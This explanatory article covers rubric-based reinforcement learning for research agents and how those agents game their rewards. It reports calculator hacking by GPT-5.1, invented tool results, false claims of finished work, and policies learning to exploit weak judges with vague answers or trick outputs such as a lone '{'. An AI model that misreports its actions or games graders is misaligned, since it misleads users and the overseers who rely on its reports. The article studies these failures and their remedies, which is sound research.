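The agents in the first two rows, including Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 with its exact-match rewards, had trained on questions with short, known answers. They scored below an untrained model with search tools, though they also started from an older model and lost points on ScholarQA-CS2 for not citing sources. Some other agents trained mostly on short answers did much better. For example, Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 50.0. Skill at finding short answers can evidently carry over to writing reports, but it doesn't always.

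Reinforcement learning on reports also raised average accuracy on three sets of short-answer questions from 58.0% to 61.3%, although the training included no short-answer questions.

DR Tulu has a higher average score than OpenAI's system only because of ScholarQA-CS2. OpenAI's system did slightly better on each of the other three benchmarks, although two of its scores come from samples of only 100 questions. On ScholarQA-CS2, the two systems met nearly the same share of the rubric (92.4% and 91.5%). They differed more in citation recall, which was 71.6% for DR Tulu and 43.1% for OpenAI's system. DR Tulu cites individual passages, while OpenAI's system cites whole web pages, so the evaluators had to download each page and search it for support.

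#### Rubrics in training and in testing

All four benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, and language models do the scoring. The benchmarks can therefore show that an agent has become better at covering points in rubrics it has never seen, but they are less informative about qualities that neither the training rubrics nor the benchmark rubrics include. On ResearchQA, the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which also supplied the rubric scores in training. The other benchmarks used different judges, so a preference specific to GPT-4.1-mini can't explain the gains there.

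The agent's improvement didn't depend on a more capable judge either. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, wrote the criteria and scored the reports, the agent's average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. But a higher training reward didn't guarantee a better agent. One run that skipped imitation earned a higher reward than the usual run and did much worse on the benchmarks.

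A smaller test showed that a report can cite its sources well and still miss key facts. Shao and colleagues took 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, for which medical experts had recorded the key facts. Systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stated those facts more often than DR Tulu did, but DR Tulu was competitive at citing sources that supported its claims and at relating those sources to each other.

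### Where should the criteria come from?

A model that writes a rubric for an existing question has to guess what a good report would contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues avoid this guess by collecting the evidence before they write the question. Their software picks a topic, such as dishwasher repair, and finds documents about it. A language model splits the topic into narrower questions, keeps those that can be answered from the documents, and splits them again, up to three levels deep. The narrowest questions become the criteria, and the model combines them into one broad question for the agent. A second model, GPT-5.1, then checks whether the question and criteria match. It revised about nine in ten pairs.

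In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) keep the original question but put more research into the rubric. A model searches repeatedly, basing each query on what it has already found. It collects facts, requirements for the answer's structure and common mistakes, and turns these into yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that the report meets. Every criterion counts equally, so a missing detail lowers the reward as much as an error that would ruin the report.

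#### How much does the source matter?

Shao and colleagues, and separately Zhu, Wei and colleagues, compared ways of writing criteria that stayed fixed during training. The table gives average benchmark scores. The columns use different benchmarks and training lengths, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Source of the criteria | DR Tulu experiment, 500 steps | DeepRubric experiment, 75 steps |
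| --- | --- | --- |
| One general rubric for all questions | 54.8 | not tested |
| A model's own knowledge of the topic | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| One search based on the question | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| A tree of evidence built before the question | not tested | 67.1 |

A single search helped slightly in one experiment and hurt slightly in the other. The rubrics, question sets and judges differed between the experiments, and each score seems to come from one training run, so the benefit of searching is uncertain. The tree did best in the experiment that included it, and it kept a small lead, at 65.6, when the researchers removed GPT-5.1's revisions.

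They also tested the criteria on 750 reports, each paired with a corrupted copy in which three to five facts, such as names and dates, had been changed. Criteria from a single search failed to score the true report higher in 99 pairs, compared with 46 pairs, or 6%, for criteria from the tree. In those cases, an agent trained on the criteria gets no more reward for the true version unless another part of the reward detects the errors.

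Zhu, Wei and colleagues report that their DeepRubric agent matched DR Tulu on three benchmarks, averaging 68.3 to DR Tulu's 68.2, after about one-thirteenth as many GPU hours. That version of DR Tulu came from training step 1,900, and the final version, after 4,000 steps, averages 69.8. The DeepRubric agent reached 69.4 when trained on twice as many questions for twice as many steps. It came close to the final DR Tulu with much less computing time, but the two projects used different hardware and search tools during training. DeepRubric's agent practised on stored copies of Wikipedia and scientific papers, which respond faster than live search.

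The cheaper method bases its questions on what the stored documents can answer rather than on what people ask. Zhu, Wei and colleagues note that this may leave out specialised fields, private data and fast-changing topics.

#### Can an agent write its own rubric?

Mei and colleagues trained a small agent on only 1,000 questions, using rubrics that GPT-5 had researched. It scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, each more than three points above the best of the other small agents they tested. The number of questions understates the work involved, because GPT-5 had to carry out a separate investigation for each rubric.

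In a version without GPT-5, the agent researched and wrote its own rubrics, trained on them, and repeated the process. After one round, it did well on multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge but worse on research tasks. Two more rounds recovered much of the loss. This suggests that a separate, stronger model isn't essential. However, an agent that doesn't know about safety recalls, and doesn't find them while searching, will leave them out of both its report and its rubric.

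### Which step earned the score?

Better scoring criteria don't show which part of an attempt deserves the credit. If an agent searches well but writes a poor report, standard GRPO discourages the good searches too, just as it discourages a good grasp if the robot then drops the cup.

#### Scoring each stage

Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, divide every attempt into planning, research, review and the final answer. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, writes separate criteria for each stage and gives each stage a score R. The return for stage k also includes part of the scores that follow it:

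$$G_k=R_k+\sum_{j>k}\lambda_{k,j}R_j$$

The weights λ determine how much credit an early stage receives for later success. GRPO then compares each stage only with the same stage in other attempts at the question.

With invented scores and every λ set to 0.5, two attempts might look like this:

| | Plan | Research | Review | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt A, score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
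| Attempt B, score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Attempt A, return | 1.80 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Attempt B, return | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If only the answer were scored, the update would make everything in attempt A less likely. With stage returns, it makes A's plan, research and review more likely and only its answer less likely.

The judge now has to recognise a good plan before anyone knows whether it will work, and a plausible plan may fail. Li and colleagues show that stage scores improve the training signal only if the information they add outweighs the judge's errors. The agent also writes its own criteria while planning. These can influence the criteria that the judge writes, but the judge doesn't use them as the scoring standard, because the agent could then set itself an easy test.

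Their system also learns from finished attempts. The same network writes advice based on an attempt, a judge scores how useful that advice would be, and the best advice goes into a memory that later attempts can consult. Stage scores and written advice each improved results over a rubric for the final answer alone, and using both worked best. The final agent averaged 55.5 on four benchmarks, which isn't comparable with DR Tulu's 65.6 because one of the benchmarks is different and harder.

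#### Crediting new evidence

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, a different Zhu from the one behind DeepRubric, give credit to single searches and page visits. For each criterion, the software keeps a list of the supporting points that the agent has found so far. When the agent opens a page, a judge scores how much new support it adds for each criterion, and the sum is the credit for that visit:

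$$c_t=\sum_k g_{t,k}$$

A search earns the credit of the pages it led to, plus a little for useful text in results the agent never opened. This resembles the information-gain rewards for short answers, but with a rubric in place of the stored answer. The software standardises the credits across all the steps in a group of attempts and adds the result to the usual advantage from the final report.

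An agent trained this way on DeepRubric's questions averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for an agent trained with ordinary GRPO. One benchmark uses held-out DeepRubric questions, which closely resemble the training data, but the lead is just as large on the other three. Kimi K3, the best of the large general models tested, averaged 63.6 with the same tools.

Like information gain, this credit discourages double-checking. Suppose an agent opens three pages. The first gives the price of a new pump and earns a credit of 1, the second confirms that price and earns 0, and the third estimates the machine's remaining life and earns 1. If these were the only steps in the group, their standardised credits would be +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. The update would make the agent less likely to confirm the price, unless a good final report outweighed the penalty. A criterion requiring two independent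 sources could prevent this, but someone would have to add it to the rubric.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

If a dishwasher is under a safety recall and the rubric doesn't cover recalls, a report that leaves it out can still earn full marks. The rubric's author can miss the same things as the agent, especially if both rely on the same search engine. The criteria that Shao and colleagues add during training help if at least one of the eight reports mentions the recall and GPT-4.1 identifies it as important.

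Originality is harder to reward because criteria drawn from existing documents mostly cover what somebody has already written. If an agent combines two sources and correctly concludes that a common repair causes a later fault, that conclusion may not appear in any document, in which case no initial criterion will mention it. A judge that reads the reports could add a criterion for it, but would have to distinguish a sound new conclusion from an invented one without a source to check against. A general criterion for originality wouldn't solve this, because an agent could satisfy it with a claim that merely sounds new.

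Rubrics also handle uncertainty badly. Suppose a criterion requires a report to state that dishwashers last about ten years, but good sources give anything from seven to fifteen. A report that gives the range and explains the disagreement might get half marks, while one that confidently repeats the ten-year figure gets full marks. If a criterion instead rewards any mention of uncertainty, an agent could earn credit by adding the same cautious sentence to every report. In their genetics test, Shao and colleagues gave credit for combining evidence if a report contained at least one statement about how its sources relate. Such a statement can show that the agent compared its sources, but not that it weighted them correctly.

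An agent's doubt is *calibrated* if the claims it calls 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Measuring this takes many claims with stated probabilities and a later check of which were true, so one report is not enough. A rubric, however, scores each report as soon as the agent has written it.

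## What do research agents do instead of research?

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as though it had searched the web. For example, if a user asked what a dishwasher costs to run for a year, the model might use the browser to multiply 280 washes by a price it remembered, then present the result as something it had looked up.

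OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this *calculator hacking* and classes it as a form of reward hacking. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour OpenAI tracked across several GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

### How often it happens

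In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the behaviour in later models. They sampled about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4, all from users who let OpenAI use their data, and removed identifying details. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking checked the model's last reply in each conversation, and its private reasoning, for each kind of misbehaviour.

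The researchers also forecast GPT-5.4's rates. They took conversations with GPT-5.2, deleted the last reply, had GPT-5.4 write a new one and ran the same graders on it. They improved this method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its real rates. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
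| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

Calculator hacking was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, although Williams and colleagues had forecast a large fall. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test set-up and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic set-up, none of their GPT-5.4 forecasts would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They correctly forecast that misstated tool results would triple.

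A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is about one in 2,800 replies, including the many that needed no search. If the model used its browser in a tenth of its replies, the rate among those would be about one in 280.

These rates don't show that a reward caused the behaviour. Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking reward hacking, but they don't identify the reward that led to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that models may learn deception in general from the text they are first trained on, or from reinforcement learning that teaches them to "'trick' fallible graders". Rates can also change for reasons unrelated to training. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation while one model was in service than between successive models, although OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those periods.

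To find out what a reward teaches, researchers have to train the same model with different rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for written answers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### What a weak judge teaches

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions using GRPO, with rubric scores as the reward. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with the same training settings.

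Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the policy's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

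With the weak judge, the training score kept rising until the end or very close to it. The panel's score, which runs from 0 to 1, did not:

| Training step | Medical, panel's score | Science, panel's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 350 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 450 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

For roughly the second half of training, the policy's score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, but the policy got no better at meeting the rubric. With the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score stayed close.

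HealthBench scores showed the same difference. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it ended at 0.316.

#### How many of the gains were false?

Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check and measured what share of them, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected.

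| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most newly credited criteria were ones the panel said the answer didn't meet. When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

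The 15% to 28% under the strong judge may be mostly ordinary error rather than something the policy learned to exploit. On the untrained model's medical answers, the strong judge wrongly credited 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 3.2%. Judging by the panel's scores, those answers met about 29% of the criteria. Before training, the judge would therefore have credited about 31% of the criteria, and roughly 16% of those credits would have been wrong. The rate stayed close to that during training.

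The strong judge matched human experts' pass-or-fail labels about as well as the panel's members did, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credits.

#### Which criteria did the policy exploit?

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the judge went wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, then had a smaller model sort the explanations. The dishwasher examples here are invented.

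| The judge's mistake | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36% | The criterion asks for the cost of a repair and of a new machine, and the report gives only the first. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 35% | The criterion asks the report to say that the warranty has expired, and the report says only that the machine is eight years old. |
| Accepting a loose match | 29% | The criterion asks how long a new pump lasts, and the report discusses how long dishwashers last. |

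The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more of the vague or incomplete answers that the judge was already misreading, without using a strange trick like the code-filled messages that caused judging errors in *GAIA2*.

### When the rubric is the problem

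A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

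| | Untrained model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only about 9% went to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, answers came to meet more of the first kind of criteria (43%, up from 28%) but slightly fewer of the second (50%, down from 52%). The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers can cover more of what a rubric lists, but they also have more room for errors.

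This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. When judging without a rubric, the panel was also told to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors, which probably counted against the trained policy. On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell much less in the same comparison, from 4.64 to 4.41.

### Do these results apply to agents that search?

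The models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study answered from memory, without a search tool, so the percentages don't apply to research agents. The judge's mistakes would probably also occur with research reports, because a judge marking a report also reads a text and decides whether it meets each criterion. Reports are usually longer than these answers, which leaves more room for partial and loose matches.

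A search agent can also misreport its actions, as GPT-5.1 did, and a judge that sees only the final report can't detect this. But a scorer can check the report against the passages the agent retrieved, as in Shao and colleagues' citation reward and their criteria against copied text.

### Why a policy finds one flaw and not another

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a policy usually exploits only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple explanation. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded tries per training step the trick's *exposure*:

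$$\text{exposure}=N\times \hat p\times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per step, p̂ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the trick, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

Suppose a research agent writes 256 reports per step. In 4% of them it cites a real but irrelevant page, and the judge accepts half of these. In 1% it invents a source, and the judge accepts 90% of these. On average, the judge then accepts about 5.1 reports with irrelevant citations per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.5) and about 2.3 with invented sources (256 × 0.01 × 0.9). The agent should therefore learn to cite irrelevant pages first, even though the judge accepts invented sources at a higher rate. The reweighting rule from the drawer experiment likewise depends on both a behaviour's reward and its starting share.

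Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems with whole-number answers, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 known tricks for fooling a judge, such as answering with a single "{", with the words "Thought process:", or with a bare claim that the answer is correct. The model used these tricks by itself in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, and in runs that started from ordinary fine-tuning, no trick became common within 300 steps. So the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples in which each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers.

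A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, predicted which trick would take hold first.

| Measure | Correct, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| How often the policy uses the trick | 2 |
| How often the judge accepts it | 6 |
| Exposure | 12 |

In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, and nine were right. For six of these runs, they had chosen two tricks so that exposure and one of the other two measures gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was right every time.

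#### Hard questions make tricks more valuable

The same tricks took hold only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about one time in six, and not on easy ones, which it solved about three times in four. GRPO's extra weight for rare outcomes helps explain this. If a response that uses a trick is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five others, its advantage is about 0.5. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

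An open-ended research question can be so hard that few attempts do well. Rubrics give partial scores, so a trick is less often the only response in its group to receive any reward.

#### What the prediction can't tell

Exposure predicts which trick appears first, but not which one the policy ends up with. In three of the six runs with two chosen tricks, the second trick later replaced the first. The judge accepted the second trick more often, so it earned more than the group's average reward once the first trick made up most of each group.

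The method also covers only tricks that someone has already listed, and these experiments used one small model on problems with definite answers. To apply it to a research agent, an engineer would have to collect suspicious behaviours, such as irrelevant citations, from the agent's own attempts and measure how often the judge accepts each one.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

#### Stronger judges

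In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. Even then, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers isn't always harder to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a further-trained version of itself. The further training raised accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted "{" as a correct answer from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. Larger judges aren't always harder to fool either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, accepted "{" on 85% of problems. The specialised judge xVerify, with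 half a billion parameters, accepted "{" and the other trick answers on at most 0.4% of problems each, and no policy exploited it. An engineer choosing a judge should therefore test it on bad answers that the policy might produce.

#### Changing the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving penalties more weight, adding criteria against specific faults and updating the rubric during training, but they didn't test any of these. The best evidence comes from a small experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which new criteria against irrelevant code made such code less common.

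Blocking one trick may only redirect the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick. In two of them, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the trick that had taken hold first in the original runs did so again. In the other two, they blocked that first trick, and a different one took hold only 10 or 20 steps later. The check on message style in *GAIA2* lasted longer, perhaps because it covered a whole type of message.

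#### Held-out panels

Scores from a panel of models not used in training can show when to stop training, which in the weak-judge runs was about halfway through. But each check requires three expensive models to grade hundreds of answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to a question, and compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. Within each run, this signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

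If both methods use the same rubric, neither can reveal a fault in it. In the strong-judge medical run, both methods showed no problem, and only the comparisons without a rubric showed that overall quality had fallen. For at least some of the held-out judging, the judge should therefore choose the better answer without a rubric.

#### Checking the sources

Checking whether cited pages support a report's claims directly targets invented sources and citations that only loosely match the claims. The evidence that this check improves training is weak, because Shao and colleagues found mixed results when they compared training with and without their citation reward.

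OpenAI has used a broader check, in which a model with web access looks for factual errors in replies. People who assessed the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time, and when they disagreed, the model had correctly found an error more often than the people had. OpenAI reports using this check to measure errors, so its results don't show what would happen if a policy were trained against it.

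Calculator hacking needs a different check. A program can compare the actions described in the model's output with the log of its tool calls. Similarly, part of Shao and colleagues' citation reward checks that the agent retrieved each passage it cites.

#### Rewarding the model for admitting failure

OpenAI's o3 model sometimes made up an answer when its browser didn't work. While training a later model, GPT-5, OpenAI made some tasks partly or entirely impossible, for instance by switching off the model's tools or making them return errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. Because OpenAI had created the obstacle, it knew that the admission was true. Rewarding any admission of failure would also reward an agent for giving up on tasks it could do.

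OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two later models. The table shows how often each model responded deceptively.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The browser returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| The coding task is impossible | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The fall from 61% to 11% is the strongest result of any remedy for misreported tool use, and it lasted through two later models. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. The improvement was also less stable in other situations. When OpenAI removed the image that a question was about, GPT-5.2 answered anyway in 54% of cases, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. When OpenAI also required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 answered in 89% of cases. OpenAI found that the model prioritized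 the format instruction over saying that it couldn't see the image.

The broken-browser test also did not predict calculator hacking. GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, did slightly better on the test than GPT-5. The test measures what a model says when its browser fails, but GPT-5.1's browser was working during the calculator hacking.
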